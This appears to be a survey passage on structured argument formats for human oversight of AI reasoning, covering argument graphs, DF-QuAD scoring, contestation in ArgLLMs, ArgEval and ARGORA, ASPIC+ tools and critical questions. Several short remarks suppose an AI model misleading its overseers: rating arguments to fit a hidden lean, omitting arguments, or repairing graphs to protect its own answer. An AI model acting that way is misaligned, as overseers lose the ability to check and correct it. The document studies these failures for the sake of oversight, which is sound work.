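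Missing premises probably explain part of the false alarms. Z3 rejects a step if it contains even a small gap or unstated assumption, and nearly everyone who writes an argument leaves out what seems obvious. When Z3 flags a step, the overseer has to decide whether the inference is bad or merely incomplete. The overseer can test this by adding the missing premise and judging whether it is believable.

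Current models are good at linking reasoning steps they are given. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested this on 2,417 questions whose answers require combining several facts. Given the correct sub-questions and their answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the exact set of links for 99 percent of the questions, and GPT-5 for 97 percent. When the models also had to break the question down themselves, Claude recovered 89 percent of the true links and GPT-5 recovered 81 percent. The older Llama 3.1 70B recovered 61 percent overall and only 34 percent on questions that needed four facts.

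Llama's most common mistake when linking supplied steps was a shortcut, which replaces a link to an intermediate step with a direct link, often to the final answer. Shortcuts appeared in 19 percent of its graphs. They make an overseer's job harder because they skip the inference that an undercut would target. Liu and colleagues also found that wrong links worsen the performance of systems that compute an answer from the graph, even when the graph passes every check of its form.

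Long traces also contain many connections that are not premise links. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) distinguishes inference from repetition, loosely related observation, and "meta-reflection", which covers planning and self-checking. If a model restates a claim ten times, the repetitions add no support, so a graph that records them as premises makes the claim look better supported than it is.

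Recent models still have difficulty finding the faulty step in the record of an agent's work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six frontier models to name the step at which a long run went wrong. On software engineering tasks, the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B named the exact step in 18 and 19 percent of runs, and the proprietary models also did poorly. The models were far better at telling whether a run had failed at all. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that accuracy in locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of runs. Premise links might help most with long agent runs, but the clearest evidence for them comes from short mathematics problems.

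### Typed claims and listed attacks

There is a right answer to whether a mathematical step follows. On contested questions, an overseer also has to weigh evidence and may need to dispute what a word means. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) introduces a richer format for such questions. Its system, CHAL, has AI agents with different philosophical outlooks criticise one another's positions, and each agent keeps its position as a structured record.

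Every item in the record has an identifier that shows its type: D1 is a definition, A1 an assumption, E1 a piece of evidence and C1 a claim. Each claim must list what it depends on and include a short chain of reasoning. In this chain, each premise cites one item, a single inference is labelled deductive, inductive or abductive (reasoning to the best explanation), and the conclusion repeats the claim. Each claim must also include a prediction that could prove it false. Agents record known objections (X1) and open questions (U1) as separate items, linked to the items they call into question.

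Definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims each have a strength s between 0 and 1, which no item may hold above that of its weakest active dependency:

s(item) ≤ min s(dependency)

A claim that cites evidence of strength 0.7 and an assumption of strength 0.5 can be no stronger than 0.5. An overseer who lowers the strength of a definition therefore also limits the strength of every claim that depends on it. Like other weakest-link rules, this one doesn't account for how many doubtful dependencies a claim has.

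The rule also gives odd results when an agent withdraws an item, because withdrawn items no longer count towards the minimum. A claim that needed two premises can lose one and keep its strength as long as the other remains. In ASPIC+, by contrast, removing a premise also removes any argument that depends on it.

A formula sets the strength of the agent's overall position, so the agent cannot simply declare it. By default, this strength is the average strength of the n active claims multiplied by n/(n + 1). Three claims of strength 0.8 give 0.6, and six give about 0.69. Giovannelli and Kent wanted to reward broad support, but the formula does not account for whether the claims are independent, so an agent could raise its position's strength by splitting one claim into several.

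Challengers choose from 27 listed strategies: ten for undermining, six for rebutting and eleven for undercutting. For example, a challenger can undermine by questioning a source, rebut by giving a counterexample, or undercut by showing that a word changes meaning between premise and conclusion. The defender must refute the challenge, concede it or defer. Another model, the adjudicator, then scores both sides.

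An exchange on free will shows why the identifiers are useful. An agent with a supernaturalist outlook cited evidence E4, that a build-up of brain activity before people act is random noise and not the start of a decision. It used E4 to support claim C1, that the experience of deliberating indicates free will. Its opponent, an empiricist, did not dispute E4 but asked why noise in the brain would imply that choices are undetermined. The adjudicator upheld this undercut. In ordinary prose, the same objection could easily have turned into an argument about the neuroscience.

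The main experiment kept the two agents, their opening positions and the topic fixed, and changed the values by which the adjudicator scored them. It ran ten debates for each setting, all with OpenAI's o4-mini. The empiricist did better in eight debates when the adjudicator judged only logic, and in all ten when logic and ethics counted equally. When the adjudicator judged only duty-based ethics, the supernaturalist did better in nine.

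This reversal is weaker than it looks from the win counts. Under the ethics-only adjudicator, 73 percent of exchanges ended unresolved, compared with 8 percent under logic alone, because the agents mostly argued about logic and gave the adjudicator little ethical disagreement to judge. The two positions also finished with the same average strength, 0.52. Still, the result shows that even with an explicit structure, whoever sets the adjudicator's standards has a large influence on which objections succeed.

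In a second experiment, adding an agent with a third outlook made all the agents' final positions vary less from one debate to the next. Neither experiment tested whether the format leads to correct answers. Giovannelli and Kent deliberately chose questions without agreed answers because earlier research had found that debate among models often does no better than a majority vote on questions with known answers. They use "truth" to mean the most defensible position. Their results cannot show whether an overseer would make fewer mistakes with CHAL's records than with ordinary text.

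### Recovering the structure from prose

Many outputs will still be written as prose, so someone has to extract the argument from them. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, built a system that picks out the statements in a text, identifies the main conclusion and works backwards to its premises. Ordinary argument graphs can't represent an undercut, which is an attack on an inference, because an arrow can point at a statement but not at another arrow. The system therefore inserts an empty node in the middle of the inference for the attack to point at. For example, suppose the argument is "The lawn is wet, therefore it rained." Someone who replies that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts that the lawn is wet but disputes that this shows it rained, so the attack points at the empty node between the two statements.

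The researchers tried the system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It identified the main conclusion in 93 percent of cases and found 73 percent of the statements the textbook's author had marked. In arguments where it found at least two of those statements, 81 percent of its links were right. Two annotators rated its handling of undercuts at 2.9 out of 3, but only eight of the arguments contained any.

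The system did poorly on longer texts. On a standard collection of student essays, it scored 0.4 out of 100 for links when it had to find the statements itself, and 23 when it received them. The scoring required exact matches, so it penalized harmless differences in where a statement begins or ends, but an earlier system that found its own statements scored 56 on the same test. Pirozelli and colleagues also saw considerable variation between runs on the same text, so two overseers could receive different premises to attack.

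The system can also add premises that the text leaves out. In one textbook argument, a teacher will have to pass every student because the college does not want to lose their fees. The system added that the board will act to prevent failures and that the teacher has to follow the board's directives. An overseer can dispute either claim, but if the author did not rely on it, the overseer has only refuted something the extraction system wrote. Asking the AI under review to state its own premises avoids this problem but lets that AI decide what to leave out.

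An extracted graph has to be checked before anyone relies on it, and developers usually give this job to another language model. Bąba and Chudziak tested this practice in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), using 112 short texts with hand-annotated argument graphs. They damaged copies of the graphs by deleting a required field, duplicating an identifier, adding a reference to a nonexistent item, or making statements support one another in a circle. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught at least 96 percent of each kind of damage in at least one of three attempts. But it also flagged 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs as defective, and for 6 percent of the undamaged graphs its verdict changed when it received the same input again. A simple program finds all four defects in about a millisecond, with no false alarms.

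The reviewer had particular trouble with undercuts, which these graphs record as exceptions to an inference. It objected to 14 percent of correct graphs with exceptions and 6 percent of correct graphs without them. It sometimes treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it, although its instructions explained the convention. An overseer who trusted this reading would count an objection as support for the argument.

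Bąba and Chudziak recommend first running exact checks on every graph, then using a solver to work out which claims survive. Language models would judge only what these tools cannot, debate would handle only uncertain cases, and people would decide whatever remained. Bąba and Chudziak have so far measured only the exact checks and the model's review. Exact checks can confirm that the evidence C2 cites exists, but deciding whether it supports C2 still requires judgement.

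### The cost of reading a graph

A structured output can contain more than the prose it replaces, and people may not read it. Chen and colleagues had 16 people use ReasonDiag on two long traces. The participants rated its help in locating wrong steps at 6.25 out of 7 on average, but the links could be hard to follow. One said that once many lines crossed, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

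*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) offers firmer evidence that layout matters, because it compared interactive formats with plain chain of thought. People who used the interactive formats judged the reasoning more accurately, and those who saw it as a graph were better at finding exactly which step was wrong. They were also faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

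A well-structured graph can still be wrong. *Graphionale* (2026) checked 180 graphs that a model had drawn to explain its answers and found structural faults in only five, all of them extra links. But among the 60 graphs that explained wrong answers, 26 contained false or invented evidence and 10 left out an essential constraint. An overseer who checked only the links would have approved nearly all of these graphs.

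Readers can save effort by starting from the answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, a mathematics student examined a 97-step trace that ended in a wrong result. She selected the final step and followed the highlighted links back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. ReasonDiag had already marked the suspect steps in red, so her success depended on the flags as well as the links.

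## Computing the answer from the argument graph

A reader who finds a faulty step in an argument graph still has to work out how it affects the answer. If a model wrote its answer first and then drew the graph to explain it, deleting a step doesn't change the answer. Several research groups have therefore built systems that calculate the answer from the graph. In these systems, a language model writes the arguments and a fixed rule turns them into a verdict. When an overseer adds an objection, the same rule updates the verdict.

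### Arguments with numerical strengths

Most of these systems use a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), which adds supports to the attacks in Dung's framework. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before considering the other arguments. A rule called a gradual semantics computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

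The usual choice is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of an argument's attackers into one number:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

It does the same for the supporters, and the number is 0 if there are none. It then compares the combined attack a with the combined support s and adjusts the base score b:

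- If s is larger than a, the final strength is b + (1 − b)(s − a).
- If a is larger than s, the final strength is b − b(a − s).
- If they are equal, the final strength is b.

Suppose the claim that a patch is safe to merge has a base score of 0.5. The argument that all tests passed supports this claim with strength 0.6. The argument that the patched build crashed under random inputs attacks it with strength 0.8. A reviewer then objects, with strength 0.5, that the old build crashes on the same inputs.

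| | Strength of the crash argument | Strength of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objection | 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4 | False |
| After the objection | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 | True |

The verdict is "true" when the claim's strength is above 0.5. A reviewer can also work out in advance how strong an objection must be to reverse the verdict. The crash argument's strength must fall below 0.6, so any objection to it stronger than 0.25 is enough.

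The formula treats every argument as a separate reason, so repetition alone can reverse the verdict. If the model had listed the passing tests twice in different words, at 0.6 each time, the combined support would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. That is more than the crash argument's 0.8, so the claim would come out at 0.52, above the midpoint.

### From a language model to a verdict

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) uses DF-QuAD to decide whether claims are true. Its method, ArgLLMs, asks a language model for one argument that supports the claim and one that attacks it. In a deeper version, the model also writes a supporting and an attacking argument for each of those two, which makes six arguments in total. The model then rates each argument from 0 to 100 percent, and these ratings become the base scores.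 The claim's base score is either a neutral 0.5, so that its final score depends only on the arguments, or the model's rating of the claim.

The researchers turned questions from three existing datasets into claims and used 500 claims from each, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires reasoning that the question does not spell out, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. For comparison, they asked the same models for a direct answer, a confidence score, or a chain of thought followed by a decision. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the eight models and uses the version with two arguments.

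| Dataset and model | Direct answer | Confidence score | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, rated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, Mixtral | 77 | 77 | 76 | 72 | 81 |
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| StrategyClaim, Mixtral | 68 | 67 | 64 | 62 | 68 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 77 | 74 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| MedClaim, Mixtral | 60 | 62 | 61 | 59 | 61 |
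| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 74 | 71 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85 | 82 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

Freedman and colleagues describe the method as comparable in accuracy to chain of thought. That is roughly right for the version with the rated start, which scored about two points lower than chain of thought on average across all 22 combinations of model and dataset.

The same averages don't show clearly what the arguments contribute. With the rated start, ArgLLMs were less than half a point more accurate than asking the model for a confidence score without arguments. With the neutral start, accuracy was almost six points lower. Part of the method's accuracy therefore comes from the model's own rating of the claim, which nothing in the graph explains. Writing six arguments instead of two changed the averages by about a point at most.

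These models are old, and newer ones may write and rate arguments better. But the gap did not shrink with the one larger model in the experiment. On MedClaim, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both lost nine points when the claim started at 0.5.

### Changing one verdict

Freedman and colleagues use the term "contestation" for a change that a user makes to the graph to correct the answer. In their example, Mixtral wrongly judged a StrategyClaim statement false because it gave a score of 0.9 to an attacking argument that contained a fallacy. Lowering the score to 0.5 corrected the verdict to "true". A user could get the same effect by adding an objection with a strength of about 0.44 against this argument, and the graph would then also contain the reason for the change.

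DF-QuAD guarantees that raising the base score of an argument that favours the claim, or adding a new one, never lowers the claim's strength. Likewise, raising the base score of an argument against the claim, or adding a new one, never increases the claim's strength. An argument favours the claim if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, so an objection to an attacker counts as favourable. Asking a chatbot to reconsider offers no such guarantee, because the model may fail to apply the correction or may change something else.

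The guarantee allows the claim's strength to stay the same after a contestation. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 whatever the other attackers' strengths are, so an overseer could refute several bad arguments among the others without changing the verdict. Freedman and colleagues note that a different semantics, the quadratic energy model, satisfies a stricter version of both properties. But no semantics can establish whether a contestation is right, so wrongly lowering a sound argument's score affects the verdict as reliably as correctly lowering a bad argument's score.

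### One correction for many cases

Contestation in ArgLLMs is local, because it affects only the claim at hand. The model builds a new graph for the next claim and can make the same mistake again. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) introduced ArgEval, a system that supports what they call global contestability, the possibility that contesting one case improves the results on others.

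ArgEval builds its graphs before any case arrives. For glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, a language model read four clinical guidelines, listed the possible treatments, and wrote arguments for and against each one, with base scores. Each argument has a formal condition for when it applies. For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a part of the brain with a critical function, or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning. When a case arrives, the model only extracts the patient's details from the description. A program removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet, and DF-QuAD computes a score for each treatment.

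The test used 360 short patient descriptions, one for each combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. With nine treatments, this made 3,240 recommendations to check. The reference labels ("recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended") came from rules that an oncologist reviewed and helped write. The main measure, the label match rate, is lenient because a score of 0.4 counts as correct for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended".

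| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model with the guidelines | 88 | 86 |
| ArgLLMs, adapted to this task (four settings) | 84–87 | 82–86 |
| ArgEval, neutral start, one layer of arguments | 69 | 88 |
| The same, with an argument template | 80 | 86 |
| ArgEval, neutral start, two layers of arguments | 85 | 79 |
| The same, with an argument template | 70 | 88 |
| ArgEval, rated start (four settings) | 44–69 | 63–77 |

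The figures are label match rates in percent. The template, which the researchers wrote with an expert, lists the questions that a medical recommendation has to address. It raised gpt-oss-20b's match rate by 11 points with one layer of arguments and lowered it by 15 points with two. For Qwen3-30B, it lowered the rate with one layer and raised it with two. Dejl and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the shared graphs, since any defect in a graph affects every patient it is used for. An overseer without reference labels could not tell which settings work well.

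The rated start had helped ArgLLMs to verify claims, but here it lowered their results by about two points, and it lowered ArgEval's by more than ten points in seven of eight comparisons. ArgEval rates a treatment before using any information about the patient, so a generally good treatment keeps its high score even for someone who should not have it. However, ArgEval takes little compute to run. With gpt-oss-20b, the plain model generated 6.6 million tokens over the whole test, while the versions of ArgEval generated between 0.6 and 2.3 million.

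The contestation case study started from the version that scored 80 percent. For an elderly patient with a tumour of the thalamus, that version had ranked two unsuitable treatments, high-dose radiotherapy and surgery, above a suitable drug. The arguments about radiotherapy were sensible, but the four in favour outweighed the two that recommended a lower dose for elderly patients. The researchers adjusted the scores until high-dose radiotherapy fell just below 0.5. The arguments about surgery were also sound, but the model had not applied them to the thalamus, so the researchers reworded the descriptions of two patient details. The label match rate across all 360 patients then rose from 80.1 to 87.8 percent, a net gain of about 250 correct labels.

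This is a large improvement from one contested case, and the best evidence so far that a contestation can spread to other cases. But the conditions were favourable. A third of the patients had thalamic tumours, so correcting how the system interpreted that location could fix many labels at once. The researchers also knew the right answer for the case they contested, and chose a version of the system with room to improve. The corrected system got only about three more labels right than the plain gpt-oss-20b model. In real use, a mistaken contestation would spread to other patients just as a correct one would.

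### Finding the argument that decided the answer

A graph with dozens of arguments leaves an overseer unsure which to examine first. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an argument matters by cutting the link between it and the argument it supports or attacks, then recalculating the strengths. In this system, several copies of a language model act as experts, each of which proposes an answer and argues for or against the others' points. The system builds a QBAF for each proposed answer and selects the answer with the greatest strength.

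In the patch example, the claim has a strength of 0.4 before the reviewer's objection. Removing the link from the crash argument would raise it to 0.8, and removing the link from the passing tests would lower it to 0.1. The crash argument has more influence, so an overseer with time for only one check should examine it.

ARGORA also discards arguments worded too similarly to one already in the graph, which limits the gain from repetition. It could still count the same evidence twice if two arguments describe it in very different terms.

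With three experts, all running GPT-4o mini, ARGORA beat every baseline on four of seven benchmarks, tied for best on one and fell behind on two. The baselines included a majority vote over three separate answers. Jin and colleagues also compared the answer with the highest base score to the answer with the highest score after the calculation. When the experts disagreed, the calculation corrected more errors than it introduced on six of the seven benchmarks. This is better evidence that the arguments help than the ArgLLMs results are, because it isolates what the graph adds to the initial ratings.

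Overseers should be cautious about one feature of the system, which can remove a link from the graph even if nobody has found anything wrong with the argument behind it. A separate call to the model, given the discussion but not the graph's scores, assesses the answers. If this assessment differs strongly enough from the graph's result, the system looks for a link whose removal would make the graph's result match the assessment. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may undermine the structure that makes the system interpretable. With the standard formula, the feature changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less on every benchmark.

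### What a QBAF cannot aim at

In a QBAF, an attack targets a whole argument. The reviewer who said that the old build also crashes was objecting that the patched build's crash doesn't show the patch to be at fault. This objection is an undercut, because it disputes the inference drawn from the crash and not the crash itself. The QBAF lowered the strength of the crash argument, exactly as if the reviewer had found evidence that the patched build never crashed.

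This loss of detail causes trouble when an argument bears on more than one claim. Suppose the graph also contains the claim that the program has a bug somewhere, and the crash supports it. The objection that the old build crashes too gives no reason to doubt this second claim, and if anything confirms it. But the objection has already lowered the strength of the crash argument, so the second claim loses support. ArgLLMs and ArgEval avoid the problem by requiring every argument to bear on only one other. The graph then needs a separate copy of the crash argument for each claim, and a reviewer who discovers that the crash report was faked has to attack every copy.

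The base scores mix the same two questions. Freedman and colleagues instruct the model to rate an argument both on how well it supports or refutes the statement and on its "correctness, accuracy and truthfulness". A score of 0.4 could mean that the premise is doubtful but the inference is good, or the reverse. An overseer who sees only the number cannot tell whether to check a source or look for an exception to the inference.

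Support can also be miscalculated when premises that only work together are entered separately. If a model enters "the tests passed" and "the tests cover the changed function" as two separate supporters at 0.6 each, they combine to 0.84. Refuting the second leaves support at 0.6, although passing tests that never run the function should count for very little. ASPIC+ avoids this by building both premises into one argument.

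Numerical strengths have an advantage when the evidence for an undercut is weak. In ASPIC+, an accepted undercut removes its target completely. In the patch example, that would leave only the passing tests and raise the claim's strength to 0.8. A QBAF reduces the crash argument's strength in proportion to the strength of the undercut, so a doubtful undercut has little effect.

Designers can restore the missing target by adding the inference to the graph as its own argument, for example "a crash in the patched build means the patch is at fault". Someone has to state the inference first, and *GroundWork* (2026) points out that source documents often leave such warrants unstated. It cites work in which language models sorted text into claims, grounds, warrants and rebuttals, but notes that users still have to inspect and correct the result. ARGORA's deletion of links comes close to an undercut,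 because it removes an argument's effect on a conclusion without changing the argument's own strength. However, it removes that effect entirely, and ARGORA uses it to explain or override an answer rather than offering it as a form of objection.

### Keeping the rules in the graph

Other systems keep the structure of ASPIC+ but drop numerical strengths. LLM-ASPIC+ (Fang and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with ASPIC+, so an objection can target a premise, an inference or a conclusion. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail how an overseer might work with such a combination. It puts a plain-English interface on a program that reasons with ASPIC−, the variant that permits rebuttals of strict conclusions, and cites an empirical study that found that allowing these rebuttals is closer to how people evaluate arguments.

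ABDA-NL treats premises as rules with no conditions, so undermining a premise counts as rebutting the argument that consists only of that premise. Undercutting remains a separate kind of attack and always succeeds. The program uses grounded semantics to label each conclusion accepted, rejected or undecided. If a user asks why a conclusion received its label, the program displays the challenges to it, identifies each as a rebuttal or an undercut, and lists the replies.

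The largest built-in example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case about who owned a baseball. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball when he was attacked, then normally he did have it. Under a second rule, the first does not apply if inconsistent testimony is unreliable and Popov's testimony was inconsistent. The second rule blocks the inference without anyone having to deny that Popov gave the testimony or argue that he lacked control of the ball. A user who thinks the second rule is too harsh can suspend the assumption that inconsistent testimony is unreliable. Before the user confirms, the program shows which conclusions would change.

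In this system, the language model answers questions about the case and translates objections from English into formal rules. A program checks that each proposed rule is well formed, and a second call to the model produces a comment on whether the rule matches the request. The user then sees the rule in both English and formal notation before deciding whether to apply it. The model never assigns a score or decides which conclusions survive. Bowers and colleagues admit that two runs may translate the same objection differently. A user who misreads the notation could therefore approve an attack on the wrong target.

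This control requires much more preparation than ArgLLMs do. The baseball case has 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, and it draws on Prakken's earlier formal reconstruction of the dispute. ArgLLMs can build a graph for any claim in a few calls to a model. Bowers and colleagues showed that their system works, but did not measure whether it helps people reach correct verdicts.

*ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) addresses how to revise a model's explanation of its own answer when new evidence contradicts it. The system turns the explanation into a Dung-style graph and computes the smallest change to the graph that gives a chosen argument the desired status. The change must satisfy an adapted version of AGM, the standard theory of belief revision. Giovannelli and Kent summarise AGM's requirements as keeping as much of the old position as possible, accepting the new information, and avoiding contradictions.

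A program can efficiently decide whether a repair exists within a given budget under grounded semantics, but under preferred semantics the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large graph. This is a further reason for an overseer to prefer grounded semantics. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA and the claim-verification dataset FEVER, ARGUS improved on the best earlier argumentation system by a relative 10.3 percent in faithfulness and 14.5 percent in contestability.

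The smallest repair to an argument graph is not always the right one. Suppose the desired status is that "the patch is safe" stays accepted, but a coverage report undercuts the only argument for it. The smallest repair may be to delete that attack, and an overseer would want to see a reason for the deletion. The overseer should also choose the desired status, because a system that chose it could use minimal repairs to protect its original answer. A Dung-style graph doesn't record the internal structure of arguments, so the repair cannot show whether the new evidence had damaged a premise or an inference.

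The five systems divide the work differently:

| System | What the language model supplies | What decides the answer | What an overseer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLMs | Arguments and scores for one claim | DF-QuAD | Scores, whole arguments, and their links |
| ArgEval | Arguments, scores and conditions for many cases, and the details of each case | DF-QuAD | The same, plus conditions and case details, with effects on later cases |
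| ARGORA | Competing answers, arguments and scores | A gradual semantics, with a possible override | Links, whose removal shows what mattered |
| ARGUS | An explanation of its own answer | Dung-style semantics | The status an argument should have |
| ABDA-NL | Translations that the user confirms | Grounded semantics | Facts, assumptions, rules and their order of strength |

### Which part of the process is faithful

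Supporters of these systems say the systems' explanations are faithful, meaning that they show what actually determined the output. Freedman and colleagues quote computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's remark that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". Dejl and colleagues call the graphs "faithful by construction". Both groups contrast these explanations with chains of thought, which may leave out what led to an answer.

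The claim is correct for the calculation itself, because anyone with the graph and the formula can recompute the verdict, and no hidden factor can enter between the graph and the verdict. An overseer who disputes a score can calculate exactly how changing it would affect the verdict, which isn't possible when a model answers in prose.

But the formula starts from arguments and scores that a language model produced, and the graph does not explain how the model arrived at them. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, support this approach but describe the internal reasoning of language models as "largely opaque". A model that already leaned towards "false" could rate the attacking argument at 0.9 for that reason alone. When the claim starts at 0.5 and has one argument on each side, the verdict depends only on which argument the model rated higher.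 The graph would then show the calculation accurately but mislead readers about why the model favoured one side. The model could also leave out an argument, and contesting the existing arguments would not reveal the omission.

In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a claim's final strength depends mostly on an unexplained starting score. Their system judged it true, with a strength of 0.75, that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument had a score of 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. From a neutral starting score, DF-QuAD would give the claim a strength of only about 0.58. It produces 0.75 only if the claim started at about 0.71, so the two arguments together raised it by roughly 0.04. The same model had called the claim false when asked directly, and nothing in the graph explains the difference.

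Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking each argument to the passage of text it came from, which would let an overseer check premises without trusting the model's score. ArgEval partly does this by recording which guideline passages mention each treatment. Neither approach explains how a model arrives at a score of 0.9 rather than 0.5 for an argument. Dejl and colleagues report that asking the model for the score directly has worked better than more elaborate methods of estimating it. ABDA-NL largely avoids the problem by having users approve every rule and set its strength, but this leaves that work to them.

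Whether people can do this work well is unknown. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application in which anyone can inspect and contest the graphs that ArgLLMs produce. But the ArgLLMs, ArgEval and ARGORA papers all leave user tests to future work. Vasileiou and colleagues list among the open questions whether people can easily find and correct mistakes in such graphs, and whether doing so takes longer than working alone. In both published examples of a successful contestation, the people who changed the scores already knew the right answer. An overseer who does not know it has to judge the argument itself to decide whether a score of 0.9 is too high.

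## How reviewers find objections to a claim

When an output marks its premises and inferences, an overseer can see what to attack but still has to think of an objection. CHAL gives its challengers a list of attack strategies. Argumentation theorists have a more developed aid, which sorts arguments by type and lists the questions most likely to expose a fault in each. Safety engineers write down every reason they can find to doubt a claim and then try to eliminate each one.

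### Questions for each type of argument

People tend to argue in a limited number of patterns, such as trusting an expert, generalising from an example or judging an action by its consequences. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued these patterns as argumentation schemes. *TRACE* (2026), a method for auditing the commitments that AI agents make, gives their number as about sixty. Each scheme comes with critical questions that test where an argument of that type may fail.

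*Critical questions in computational models of legal argument* (Walton and Gordon, 2005) gives the example of a medical examiner who says that tissue from a crime scene matches the suspect's DNA. A court that concludes on that basis that the tissue matches is using the scheme for argument from expert opinion. The scheme's premises are that the source is an expert in some field and that the source asserts a statement belonging to that field. Its conclusion is that the statement may plausibly be taken as true.

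Prakken (2011), in *An overview of formal models of argumentation and their application in philosophy*, treats an argumentation scheme as a defeasible rule and its critical questions as pointers to counterarguments. The table gives his classification of the six critical questions for expert opinion, and Walton and Gordon's view of who must produce evidence once each question is asked. The bad answers in the table are invented.

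| Critical question | A bad answer | Attack | Who needs evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How credible is the expert? | The examiner has bungled earlier tests | Undercutting | The defender |
| 2. Is the source an expert in this field? | She knows pathology but not DNA testing | Undermining | The defender |
| 3. What did the expert say that implies the claim? | She said only that the suspect could not be ruled out | Undermining | The defender |
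| 4. Is the expert trustworthy? | She is the victim's cousin | Undercutting | The challenger |
| 5. Do other experts agree? | A second laboratory found no match | Rebutting | The challenger |
| 6. Does the assertion rest on evidence? | Nobody ran the test | Undercutting | The defender |

Walton and Gordon reason that anyone who appeals to an expert assumes that the expert is credible, works in the right field, said what the argument needs and had evidence for it. Asking about any of these assumptions is therefore enough to suspend the argument until the defender answers. But a challenger who raises question 4 (bias) or question 5 (disagreement) has to produce some sign of the problem.

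In Prakken's account of Walton's theory, by contrast, the defender has to answer only questions about premises, and anyone who suggests an undercut or a rebuttal must support it. The two accounts therefore conflict over questions 1 and 6. They also classify question 5 differently. In a computer model by Gordon that the 2005 paper describes, disagreement among experts is an undercut because it cancels the inference.

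For AI oversight, Walton and Gordon's treatment of question 6 seems better because an AI system can report what it consulted, while an overseer can rarely prove that a claim has no support. But if suspicions of bias counted without evidence, a challenger could block any claim just by alleging bias. Requiring evidence also makes it harder to defeat sound claims with careless undercuts, since undercuts always succeed in ASPIC+.

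American lawyers disagree about how much evidence a challenger needs to defeat a presumption. Walton and Gordon describe a dispute over a letter. The law presumes that a properly addressed and posted letter arrived, but the addressee testifies that he checks his mail every day and never received it. Under the "bursting bubble" theory, any evidence against the presumption defeats it, so his testimony is enough. Under the rival theory, he has to show that the letter more likely than not failed to arrive. Undercuts in ASPIC+ work much like the bursting bubble theory. An overseer might prefer that theory when a mistaken approval would do serious harm, and the rival theory when delay would do more harm than error.

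Many AI outputs recommend an action. These fit another scheme that Prakken discusses, in which someone should do something because it has a good result. Suppose an agent proposes to delete old log files to free disk space. An overseer can ask whether deletion would free much space (undermining), whether it would also destroy records the team needs (rebutting), and whether compressing the files would work as well (undercutting). ArgEval's template for medical recommendations applies the same idea.

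Sometimes a reviewer's best question is "why?". In one of Prakken's examples, Paul wants to convince Olga of a claim that he has derived in two steps, but he mentions only the last step because an argument with fewer stated parts offers fewer targets. Olga asks why she should accept his premise, and Paul reveals the belief behind it. She has an argument against that belief, so he withdraws the claim and his argument for it. If Olga had accepted whatever she could not contradict, she would have accepted a claim that their combined information did not support. An AI system that aims for approval has the same incentive to leave out parts of its argument.

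### Models that question themselves

*Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) builds eight critical questions, based on Toulmin's model of argument, into the way a model reasons. Two concern the premises, such as whether evidence or accepted facts support them. Most of the others concern the step to the conclusion, such as whether the logical connections are valid.

In this method, a model first writes a plan that divides its reasoning into premises and conclusions, before answering the user. It then checks the plan against the eight questions. If at least seven answers are favourable, it follows the plan to write its reply. Otherwise it starts again. After five failed rounds, five favourable answers are enough, and after ten rounds the model uses its latest plan regardless.

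Castagna and colleagues tried this on five models from 2024, using 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. GPT-4o graded the replies from 1 to 10. Scores were about 5 percent higher on average than those of both the plain models and models told to think step by step. For two of the models, the researchers also tested a version that wrote the plan but skipped the questions. The plan alone produced about half of the improvement. On reasoning, the questions added only 0.1 points to Llama 3.1 70B's average, or two points in total over 20 answers.

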